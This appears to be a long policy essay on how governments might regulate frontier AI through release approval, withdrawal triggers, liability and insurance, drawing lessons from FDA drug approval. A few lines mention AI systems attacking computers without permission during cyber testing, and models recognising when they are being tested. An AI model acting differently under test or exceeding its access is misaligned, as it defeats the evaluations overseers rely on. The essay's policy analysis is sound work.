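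The best combination of approval, withdrawal and liability rules depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people who don't pay for it, as when a vaccine also protects the recipient's neighbours. If that share is large, companies test and develop too little, so the regulator should drop liability and make its approval and withdrawal standards more lenient than the ideal. If the share is small, the regulator should keep those standards at the ideal and use liability to discourage companies from pursuing too many doubtful products.

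The three models disagree mainly about how people learn what AI's effects are. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans argues that a laboratory can show only the direct effects. He gives the example of schools, where AI might first demotivate students by making assessment harder and later help them through personal tuition. Both are right about different risks. Testers can find out whether a model can break into a simulated company network before it is widely used, but they could not have predicted in a laboratory how chatbots would affect homework.

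A regulator should therefore lean towards waiting when the risk is catastrophic misuse (Acemoglu and Lensman), and towards learning from limited use when the concern is everyday social effects (Gans). Waiting for test results becomes less useful as models get better at recognising tests, but learning about a catastrophe from real use does not become any safer.

Henry and colleagues offer the most useful framework for a regulator with real powers, but two of their assumptions fit frontier AI badly. They assume that everyone sees the test results, but AI developers can hide theirs. In their main model, they also assume that harm builds up for as long as the product is on sale, so withdrawing it prevents most of the harm. They acknowledge that withdrawal comes too late if the damage happens in a single event.

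### Permission with conditions

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a two-stage policy. The regulator first decides whether to release a system immediately or try it in a restricted setting. After a trial, it either releases the system to the public or withdraws it. They prefer this to a tax on expected harm because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe each developer's beliefs.

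Limited access can restrict the number of users, the kind of customer or what the system may do. The US government used a strict version in 2026 when it vetted the first customers for GPT-5.6. To learn anything, the regulator has to decide beforehand what it wants to find out. It also has to choose users who resemble the later ones, because it can't learn how teenagers use a chatbot from a trial with careful banks.

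When permission to deploy a system has an expiry date, it ends unless the developer applies again with new evidence. This returns the burden of proof to the developer, whereas without an expiry date officials have to build a case for withdrawal while the system stays on sale. The date has to suit the product. A two-year permission means little for a model that its developer will replace in four months, unless the same conditions apply to the replacement.

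A regulator can also approve a system on condition that the developer completes further tests by a deadline, much as the FDA does with accelerated approval for some drugs. Once the system is on sale, the developer has little reason to hurry. If the system earns $100 million a month and there is a 30 percent chance that the tests will end those sales, each month of delay is worth $30 million to the developer on average. The deadline therefore needs to carry a penalty of more than $30 million for each month of delay, or automatic suspension if the developer misses it.

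Regulators can put the withdrawal level in Henry and colleagues' model into practice by setting triggers for withdrawal. Before release, the regulator and the developer agree to suspend the AI system after, for example, two confirmed attacks by it on computers it had no permission to access. Agreeing early helps because nobody yet knows whose interests the rule will hurt, and because it makes later incidents harder to explain away. But triggers cover only foreseen harms, and the developer usually holds the records that show whether such a harm has occurred.

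These conditions matter only if the regulator can withdraw the system and will do so. Withdrawal requires legal power, timely data, staff who can interpret the data, and a developer that still controls the model. In the two-period example, suppose the limited release exposes 95 percent of unsafe systems and the regulator acts on that evidence 90 percent of the time. The regulator then stops about 86 percent of unsafe systems, and the limited release is worth about 7.5, less than the 8 from releasing to everyone at once.

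Regulators become less willing to withdraw a system as people come to depend on it. The regulator should approve the earlier system, with B = 5 and H = 495, if the chance that it is unsafe is below 1 percent. Suppose that a year later, customers have rebuilt their software around it, and withdrawal would cost them another 15. The regulator should now leave it on the market unless that chance exceeds 20/500, or 4 percent. So even an official who ignores all lobbying has good reason to tolerate more risk after release than before it. Limited access also helps, because fewer customers come to depend on the system before the regulator has to decide. Requiring hospitals and power companies that use the system to keep a working substitute would also make withdrawal easier.

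If a regulator can withdraw its approval, customers may hesitate to build on the product. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) analyses when a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision. It studies company mergers, where, as with AI, information about the effects appears only afterwards, and where undoing the deal is costly. Such a promise may be sensible for a minor model update with small risks, but it would be reckless for a system whose main dangers are still unknown.

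### What waiting costs

The public loses about the same benefit with each period of delay, while the regulator usually learns less from each extra round of testing. In the example, the average harm from release is 10. If one month of tests catches 80 percent of unsafe systems, it removes 8 of that harm. A second month that catches 80 percent of the remainder removes only another 1.6. If the public loses a benefit of 3 with each month of delay, only the first month of testing is worthwhile.

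Waiting can be less valuable when a rival might release a similar model during the delay. The rival's model would reduce both the harm that waiting prevents and the benefit that waiting gives up, but not always equally. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a foreign company releases a model with the same flaw, and that criminals would use this model but domestic hospitals would not be allowed to buy it. Waiting then prevents an average harm of 8 instead of 10 but still gives up the benefit of 9, so immediate release becomes the better choice.

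A short delay can still be useful if people use it to prepare, even if no test results arrive in that time. Hospitals could repair their software, perhaps using limited access to a model that finds flaws, before criminals get the same model. Gans treats such preparation as a kind of insurance, and in his model a regulator that expects to reduce the damage has less need to learn about that damage through rapid adoption.

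Delay also widens the gap between what a company uses internally and what everyone else has. If a developer finishes a new version every three months and each review takes nine months, its staff may be working with a model three versions ahead of the public's. The company can use the newest model to write software, do research and build the next one, while outside researchers and network defenders cannot study it. The regulator also loses a source of information, because it hears about many faults from users.

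### Where a rule on release stops working

A rule on public release does not cover a developer's internal use of a model. The attacks on real targets during cyber evaluations happened in testing, so no decision about public release would have prevented them. A strict release rule may even lead companies to use models internally more, because a company that cannot sell access to a model can still profit by using it. A government would need separate rules for internal use, such as a requirement that developers report and secure any model above a set level of capability when they begin to use it themselves.

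Open-weight release causes the opposite problem, because the developer loses control along with the regulator. The first customer in a limited group can copy the model for everyone else. Expiry dates and triggers have no effect on the copies, and a failed follow-up test arrives too late. In the two-period example, releasing to everyone was worth 8 because the regulator withdrew an unsafe system after one period. If nobody can withdraw it and the harm of 100 recurs in the second period, the value becomes

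0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 = −2

Waiting for conclusive tests is still worth 9, so its advantage over immediate release grows from 1 to 11.

A developer could offer a model through its own servers first and publish the weights later. Hosted use would reveal common faults while the developer could still correct them, but it would not show what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards. The regulator would therefore want testers to have the full weights before publication, with enough time and computing power to try removing the safeguards themselves.

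## Can liability and insurance take the place of approval?

A government could skip approval, let developers release what they like and make them pay for any harm that follows. The developer, rather than an official, would then judge the safety evidence before release. It knows the most about the system and would have its own money at stake.

The legal economist Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains why this can work. Suppose a developer spends x on precautions, the chance of an accident is then p(x), and an accident does harm h. The best level of spending for society is the one that minimises

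x + p(x)h

A developer that pays for all the harm it causes bears the same total cost as society, so it takes every precaution worth taking and no others. The developer in the earlier example, which skipped three more months of testing, would have waited if it had to pay for all the damage from an attack.

The result holds for strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Courts apply negligence to most accidents, and a company then pays only if it took too little care. The court has to decide how much care was enough, so it still has to judge the evidence, but after the harm has occurred. A careful developer also pays nothing for the risk that remains, so it has no reason to count that risk when it decides how many models to release.

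### Four conditions

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four things that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

One reason to favour liability is that developers know their models best. However, governments know more about possible attackers, and a developer that underestimates a danger will take too little care even if it expects to pay for all the harm it causes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sees overconfidence as a real problem in frontier AI, a young industry with many venture-backed companies.

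One weakness of liability is that developers may escape lawsuits. A hospital may never learn which model its attackers used, and if the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer has no record of it either. As with fines for hiding test results, courts could in theory raise damages to make up for this. If victims successfully sue in only one case out of five, damages would be five times the harm. But someone has to estimate that fraction, and multiplied damages are more likely to exceed what the company owns.

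Victims may lose in court even when they know which model was involved. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which the plaintiff says ChatGPT encouraged. The company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Administrative costs matter less here. Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more in legal and other expenses for every dollar a victim receives. But those costs arise only after harm, whereas a regulator has to review harmless products too. This is a strong argument against reviewing thousands of small AI products, but a weak one against reviewing frontier models, because few companies make them and the possible harm is so large.

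### When the harm is larger than the company

The most troublesome condition is the developer's ability to pay. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in harm, its developer has $20 billion, and a $0.5 billion precaution would remove the risk. The precaution would reduce society's expected loss by $1 billion. But because the developer can lose only $20 billion, the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by just $0.2 billion, which is less than the precaution costs, so it won't buy it. It would do so only if it had more than $50 billion to lose.

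*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that the negligence rule weakens incentives less than strict liability does in this situation. Suppose a different precaution costs $0.15 billion and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it saves the developer only $0.1 billion. Under the negligence rule, it saves $0.2 billion if courts treat it as sufficient care, because the developer then owes nothing. But the courts have to know that this was the right precaution to demand.

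The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in Noema that a company also has no financial reason to reduce the damage if it would go bankrupt either way. A safeguard that reduced the harm from $100 billion to $30 billion would be worth nothing to the developer in the example.

Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the largest AI companies could cover many liabilities themselves, but that a major incident could still overwhelm them. Insurers who specialise in AI put the companies' potential legal liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. A high share price offers victims limited protection, because much of it reflects expected future sales that a disaster could wipe out.

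Governments could require developers to hold a minimum amount of capital. In the example, a little over $50 billion would be enough to make the developer buy the precaution. Shavell objects that such a rule shuts out companies that could pay for the harm they cause on average, though not for the worst accident. A small developer whose models do $5 million of expected harm a year would have to leave the market to a few very large companies.

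### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance lets smaller companies stay in the market. If the developer had to insure against the full $100 billion loss, a fair premium would be $1 billion without the precaution and almost nothing with it. The developer would therefore spend $0.5 billion on the precaution to avoid the premium.

This works only if the insurer can check whether the developer has taken the precaution. If it cannot, the premium is the same with or without the precaution, so the developer saves nothing by taking it. Without insurance, the developer would at least have its own $20 billion at risk, so insurance makes it more careless. The premium would still discourage releases that are not worth their risk, but it would no longer reward the developer for making a release safer.

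Insurers can discourage carelessness through deductibles, inspections and refusing to pay after gross negligence. Trout finds examples of insurers enforcing safety codes and paying for research, but also of insurers underpricing risks to win customers or helping clients hide information. He thinks insurance can help most with catastrophes that harm people who aren't a company's customers, because customers put little pressure on the company to prevent them. He proposes a mandate that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages the main developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring with its own subsidiary. Trout has an interest in the question because he works for an AI insurance start-up, though he says the company did not fund the paper.

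A mandate of this kind works only if insurers are willing to take the risk, and in 2026 few are. Hindustan Times reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. The harm in the example is 2,000 times as large. The head of another AI insurer said that the cover the biggest developers want "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". A law that required billions of dollars of cover now would amount to a ban.

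Small policies also give insurers little reason to investigate catastrophic risks. An insurer with a 1 percent chance of paying out $50 million expects to lose $500,000. It might run simulations to see how often a model makes ordinary mistakes, but it would not spend millions of dollars to find out whether the model could help someone make a virus.

For businesses that use AI, the market is moving in two directions:

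- **General liability.** In January 2026, the body that writes standard US policy wording published optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* adds that the insurer Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for any use of AI by anyone. AIG also sought permission to exclude AI but told a regulator that it had no immediate plans to do so, according to *The coverage gap*.
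- **Cyber insurance.** Leading insurers now state that they do cover AI incidents, but often only up to a low limit. A policy worth $5 million might pay $500,000 for an AI claim, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026).

Many older policies still cover AI losses because they don't exclude AI, as Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) explains. Insurers worry most that thousands of businesses rely on the same few models. An executive at the broker Aon said the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 claims from a single AI provider's mistake. Insurance depends on losses mostly happening separately, and a fault in a shared model can cause many at once.

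### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s, when the US government wanted companies to build reactors but private insurers could not cover the worst accidents. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes how the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the industry's liability for radiation damage to the maximum insurance available to it. Since amendments in 1975, the other reactor operators have had to contribute when an accident exhausts one plant's insurance, which gives each operator a reason to care how safely the others work.

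Europe's Paris Convention also uses layers of funding. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), it requires at least €700 million of private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together.

In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposes a similar system for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for defined catastrophes, and victims could claim only from them, so that insurers would not have to cover the same accident for several companies. The law would also cap the developer's liability. Because bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, Trout would set the cap well above what developers could afford and make them insure up to it.

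Whether this helps depends on the level of the cap. With a $60 billion cap and full insurance, the developer in the example would pay a premium of $0.6 billion, so it would buy the $0.5 billion precaution. If Congress instead copied Price-Anderson, it would cap liability at the amount of insurance available, say $1 billion. The developer's expected liability would then be $10 million, compared with $200 million with no cap and no insurance, so applying the nuclear rule to AI as it stands would probably make developers less careful.

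Some industry officials want the US government to cover losses above what insurers will pay. That would help victims, but unless each developer paid a fee based on its own risk, taxpayers would bear that risk and developers would have no added reason to reduce it.

A radiation leak also comes from a known plant with one operator, whereas an AI disaster might involve a developer, a company that built a product on the model, and a criminal who misused it. Insurers and courts would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident before they could divide the costs. Even with Price-Anderson, nuclear operators need a licence, so the Act is not an example of insurance replacing approval.

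### Extra damages for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. He wants courts to make developers pay for those disasters in advance, by adding punitive damages when a developer causes a smaller, related accident.

Suppose the developer with $20 billion also has a 10 percent chance of causing a related accident that does $1 billion of harm. The total expected harm is $1.1 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $0.3 billion, because it could not pay for most of the disaster. If courts add $8 billion in punitive damages to the smaller accident, the developer's expected payments rise to $1.1 billion. It can afford the $9 billion bill, and it now has the right incentive to prevent both the accident and the disaster.

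However, a repair that prevented only the smaller accident would save the developer $0.9 billion and society $0.1 billion. The developer might therefore remove the warning signs and leave the disaster as likely as before. The discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges this danger and suggests tying punitive damages closely to how much preventing the smaller harm also reduces the larger risk. A court would then have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, which liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

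Weil concedes that his scheme deters only large disasters that tend to come with smaller, more likely incidents. A leak of private data may well precede a worse one, but a model may help one person make a dangerous virus without any smaller incident beforehand. A near miss that hurts nobody also gives no one grounds to sue.

### Strict liability in court

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, also argues that courts should treat frontier AI development like blasting with dynamite and hold developers strictly liable for harm to others. US courts usually apply this kind of strict liability only to activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, considers the second requirement a mistake, because it exempts common activities however dangerous they are. For now, the requirement is an obstacle to Weil's proposal,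 since millions of people use AI every day. Weil could answer that developing frontier models is uncommon, because only a few companies do it.

Making developers pay for all the harm they cause can also block releases that would benefit society. Suppose a model would bring the public $5 billion in benefits, earn its developer $1 billion and do $2 billion of expected harm. Society would gain from the release, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would cancel it. For similar reasons, the economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that meeting safety standards should sometimes reduce or remove a company's liability. This would be risky for AI while the standards are weak, because a company that met them would have little reason to do more.

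Early AI lawsuits rely mainly on product liability. In May 2025, a federal court let defective-design claims against the chatbot maker Character Technologies go ahead. The case settled before a ruling on the merits, and lawyers disagree about what the court decided. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the court left open whether a chatbot is a product, while National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court held that Character Technologies' chatbot is one. The answer matters because product liability does not normally apply to services, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service.

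A California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, most of them about psychological harm to users. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally, with claims that include strict liability, according to National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026). The same month, a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a child. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) reports that the judge distinguished the platforms' design from their content, which federal law protects. Plaintiffs suing AI companies can use the same argument, but Meta expects to win on appeal.

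These cases could make chatbots safer for vulnerable users, but they provide little evidence about how a court would handle a pandemic or an attack on hundreds of hospitals.

### Where review before release is still needed

Liability works best where the developer can pay and the victim can show what happened. *The coverage gap* gives the example of Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company seeking more than $110 million from Google over AI search summaries that allegedly contained a false claim that the state had sued the company. Google can pay that amount, and Wolf River alleges in its complaint that it lost $25 million in sales when customers cancelled contracts after seeing the false claims. A regulator could hardly have found this error before release.

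| Harm | Can the developer pay? | Can victims trace the harm? | Best main safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False statements about a business | Yes | Usually | Liability |
| An AI agent deletes a customer's files | Usually | Yes | Liability and contracts |
| A chatbot worsens a user's mental illness | Usually | Often disputed | Liability and basic safety standards |
| Criminals use a model to attack many hospitals | Perhaps not | Often not | Review before release |
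| A model helps someone start a pandemic | No | Perhaps not | Review before release |
| People slowly lose skills | Unclear | No | Monitoring and limited use |

Liability can still help where review is necessary. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) describes a regulator that sets one standard for all companies because it cannot see how dangerous each one is. The threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous companies do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can set it lower than it otherwise would. But if companies are too unlikely to be sued, or too poor to pay, lawsuits add nothing and the regulator has to rely on the standard alone. A regulator could therefore relax its rules on wrong answers because users can sue, but it should not relax its tests for biological weapons for that reason.

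Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees with colleagues who see liability mainly as a stopgap until regulation arrives. His current proposal, as Harvard College (2026) summarised it, combines strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. Someone would have to measure those capabilities before release, and a developer that no insurer would cover could not release its model. This is close to approval, except that an insurer would make the decision and would lose money if it was wrong.

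## What does drug approval show about deciding on partial evidence?

Drug regulators have been deciding whether to allow products with uncertain dangers for most of a century, and researchers have studied the results of many of those decisions. The FDA's record is therefore the best evidence of what review before release achieves and where it fails.

### How a new drug reaches patients

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must show that the drug is safe and effective. After testing it on animals, the company needs the FDA's permission to test it on people. Phase I trials look for toxic effects, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase II trials test the drug on a limited number of patients, and Phase III trials test it on hundreds or thousands. The FDA has traditionally expected at least two well-controlled trials before approval, according to *Analysis of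 Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. *From Signal to Certainty* puts the median cost of each trial that supports an approval at about $19 million.

The company and FDA staff agree in advance on the outcomes that will count as success, such as survival after two years. Carpenter and Ezell add that the FDA sees the trials and their results at roughly the same time as the company. A company can't easily hide a trial, because it has to register the drug with the FDA first and because hospitals, doctors and outside statisticians take part.

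The company then submits its data to FDA reviewers, who sometimes consult a panel of outside experts. If the FDA approves the drug, it also approves the label, which lists the diseases the drug treats, the dose and the known dangers. The company may promote the drug only for the uses on the label. Doctors may still prescribe it for other uses, so the system relies partly on their judgement.

The FDA rarely waits until every question has an answer before approving a drug. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that 97 of the 110 new drugs approved from 2009 to 2012 came with at least one study that the company had to carry out afterwards. Doctors and companies also report side effects after approval, and the FDA can order new warnings, demand more studies or take the drug off the market.

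### Thalidomide and the missing evidence

The FDA did not always have these powers. In 1937, the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of an antibacterial drug after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded with a 1938 law that required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But *Certified Safe* points out that the FDA had only 60 days to reject an application, and if it did nothing, the company could start selling.

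In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA a month earlier. Nobody at the FDA knew then that thalidomide caused birth defects. Kelsey objected that the application relied heavily on doctors' favourable impressions and contained too little evidence about how the body absorbed the drug or the effects of long-term use. She declared it incomplete, so the 60-day review period restarted each time Merrell resubmitted it.

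Early in 1961, Kelsey read a letter in a British medical journal linking thalidomide to nerve damage in people who had taken it for months. She asked Merrell what it knew about the nerve damage, then asked for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, because a drug that damaged adults' nerves might also harm a foetus. Merrell contacted the FDA about 50 times and complained to her superiors that she was being unreasonable.

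In November 1961, a German doctor linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. *Certified Safe* counts 17 in the United States, where Merrell had already given the drug to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called clinical trials. Many of these doctors kept no records, so the FDA learned almost nothing from a limited release that exposed thousands of patients.

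Kelsey applied a sensible burden of proof, though people often credit her with foresight. Other sedatives were available, so a delay did patients little harm, while the possible damage was permanent. In the break-even formula, B was small and H was large. Her approach would have been much harder to defend for the first treatment of a fatal disease. Thalidomide is also only one memorable case, and a reviewer who was equally strict with a good drug would not have become famous.

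The thalidomide scandal helped pass the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could no longer start selling it just because the FDA had missed its deadline. The agency also got 180 days instead of 60 to review an application, and more control over human trials. Much of the law addressed a different problem from the one that prompted it. Proof of effectiveness, its best-known requirement, would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the drug worked well as a sedative.

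### What caution and haste have done

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had done patients more harm than good. Companies introduced more than 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year in the eight years after it. Peltzman used earlier trends to estimate how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and he attributed nearly all of the drop to the law. He found little sign that companies were selling fewer useless drugs. He estimated that the overall loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their spending on medicines.

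Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that other countries had one too. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. They found that the productivity of drug research had fallen in both countries, but considerably more in the United States, which suggests the law caused only part of the decline. Counting new drugs also gives a cure for a fatal disease the same weight as another version of an existing sedative, so the decline may overstate what patients lost.

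The painkiller Vioxx illustrates the danger of approving a drug too broadly and too early. The FDA approved it in 1999. The next year, a trial of about 8,000 patients found heart attacks in 0.4 percent of patients taking Vioxx and 0.1 percent of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Vioxx's maker, Merck, argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Merck was right.

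Vioxx stayed on sale for four more years, and from 2002 its label included information about heart risk. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, after a trial of whether it prevented growths in the colon. Among the trial's roughly 2,600 participants, 46 of those taking Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of those on a placebo. About 80 million people had taken the drug by the time it was withdrawn. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Doctors had little chance of linking individual cases to Vioxx, because heart attacks are common in older people. Thalidomide, by contrast, caused injuries so unusual that a few attentive doctors could trace them to the drug.

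*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) gives a better sense of how often approvals go wrong than a single scandal can. The study followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years, and counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new "boxed" warnings (the most prominent kind on a label) and public safety alerts. Of the 222 drugs, 71 (32 percent) had at least one of these events, and the first came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

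Most of these approvals were not mistakes. Only 3 of the 123 events were withdrawals, and in the other cases the FDA thought a warning was enough. The study is therefore better evidence of how much regulators still have to learn at the time of approval than of how often they should have refused. It also suggests that fast review is not dangerous in itself. Drugs that the FDA approved just before a legal deadline had 1.9 times the rate of safety events of other drugs, but those it reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate. Reviewers may finish quickly when the evidence is clear, but rush unclear cases as a deadline approaches.

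An AI regulator would have to learn of problems much faster than a drug regulator does. If a model's problems took 4.2 years to appear, its developer would have replaced it several times by then, perhaps with models that had the same fault.

### Accelerated approval

By the late 1980s, people with AIDS were demanding access to drugs that the FDA had not finished reviewing. In 1992 the agency introduced accelerated approval for serious diseases, which lets a company get a drug approved based on its effect on a surrogate, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For a cancer drug, the surrogate might be tumour size, because doctors can see a tumour shrink long before they know whether patients live longer. The company then has to run confirmatory trials to check for the real benefit.

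A surrogate resembles the proxy tasks that AI testers use, and both can mislead. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) reports that surrogates in cancer trials have only a weak to moderate association with survival or quality of life. It cites earlier research on cancer uses that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2017. Of the uses whose benefit the FDA later accepted as confirmed, only 20 percent helped patients live longer. More than half of all accelerated approvals relied on a surrogate again in the confirmatory trial, so that trial often had the same weakness as the original one.

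Naci and colleagues also estimated what patients gained from early access. They studied 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020, and about 179,000 people in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. The early-access period ran from accelerated approval until the FDA granted regular approval, the drug lost its approval for that use, or 2020 ended. The researchers used survival figures from the trials to compare each drug with the treatment patients would otherwise have received.

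About 80 percent of the patients took a drug for a use that later won regular approval, and 17 percent for one that later lost its approval. Forty-five percent got a drug shown to lengthen lives. Early access added about 76,000 years of life, or roughly five months per patient, and Medicare spent an extra $263,000 for each of those years. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, accounted for 68 percent of the gain. The estimate of years gained is probably somewhat high, because the researchers counted unclear prescriptions as being for the use that lengthened lives. It also leaves out side effects and quality of life.

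Early access can therefore be worthwhile even if most of the drugs do little, because a few of them help a lot. But this is only true if the harm from the failures is limited. A useless cancer drug harms the people who take it and wastes money. If one AI model in 90 helped someone start a pandemic, the benefits of the three best models might not make up for it.

### The follow-up that came late

Companies have often failed to finish the trials they promised. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined 278 drug applications. Of these, 104 had unfinished trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Drugs with ordinary approvals have a similar problem. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which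 found that five years later, their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

A second report by the HHS inspector general, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), examined how the FDA had handled 24 accelerated approvals and criticised three. The FDA had granted each of the three despite concerns from its own reviewers or outside advisers.

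| Drug and disease | Accelerated approval | Confirmatory trial | What happened to the drug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makena, for preventing premature birth | 2011 | Failed in 2019 | Left the market in 2023 |
| Exondys 51, for Duchenne muscular dystrophy | 2016 | Delayed | Still on sale in early 2025 |
| Aduhelm, for Alzheimer's disease | 2021 | Stopped before it finished | Biogen announced its withdrawal in 2024 |

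Aduhelm (aducanumab) is the most controversial of the three. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in 2019 because an early analysis suggested they would fail. With more data, the company concluded that a high dose had slowed patients' decline in one trial but not the other. In November 2020, ten of the FDA's outside advisers voted against treating the positive trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, one was uncertain, and none voted in favour.

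The FDA granted Aduhelm accelerated approval in June 2021 because the drug removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Experts disagreed about whether removing amyloid would help patients, and the FDA had not asked its advisers to consider accelerated approval.

*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report on an 18-month investigation by the staff of two House committees, called the approval process "rife with irregularities". The FDA's records showed 13 meetings with Biogen, but the investigators found at least 40, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Watchdog flags flaws in FDA's fast-track drug approvals*. Common Dreams reported that agency officials also wrote at least one paragraph of Biogen's part of a document for the outside advisers. A company and a regulator need to talk while they plan trials, but the advisers could not act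 as an independent check if the agency was helping the company persuade them.

Medicare provided another check in 2022, when it decided to pay for Aduhelm only for patients in clinical trials. This left the drug with very few buyers. *A review of public comments* found that most of the comments Medicare received said there was too little evidence of benefit. In 2024 Biogen made a business decision to give up both the drug and its confirmatory trial, so the trial never settled whether Aduhelm helped patients.

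Aduhelm's accelerated approval was atypical. The FDA followed a consistent approach for the other 21 drugs in the inspector general's sample, according to Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG Reviews FDA's Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab* (2025). BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) reports that the review found no misconduct or systemic problems. The FDA agreed to keep better records of its contacts with companies, but rejected advice that would have sent more applications to its internal council on accelerated approval.

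### How to make a company keep its promise

In December 2022, Congress changed the law to let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. AJMC (2025) credits this change with bringing more oversight. Companies must also report their progress every six months, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs.

Starting the trial early matters because a company is most willing to cooperate while it still needs permission to sell. Trials also become harder to run once a drug is on sale, since few patients will risk getting a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug. Before allowing an AI release, the regulator could require that monitoring works, outside evaluators have access and follow-up tests have begun.

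A missed deadline should also count as evidence. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* studied 102 cancer drug uses that moved from accelerated to regular approval. The most beneficial uses tended to move soonest, while those with low benefit or safety concerns took longer. Some delays have innocent causes, such as a shortage of patients to enrol when a disease is rare, but a regulator should not assume that a late result will be average.

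Makena stayed on the market for four years after its trial failed because the FDA had to build a case for withdrawing it. If the approval had expired unless the trial succeeded, Makena's maker would have had to justify keeping it on the market. The follow-up also needs to measure what the regulator cares about. A developer that wins conditional approval with a proxy test of hacking skill should have to report what users tried to do with the model and how often its safeguards stopped them, rather than pass another proxy test.

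Medicare's decision shows the value of a second body that can say no. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes doctors and insurers as a second line of defence when the FDA is too lenient, and finds that AI has little comparable. Large customers such as hospitals and government agencies could fill part of this role, for example by refusing to buy a model whose developer was late with its tests. But customers have no particular reason to care about harms to third parties, so they would do little to prevent them.

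### Would an FDA for AI work?

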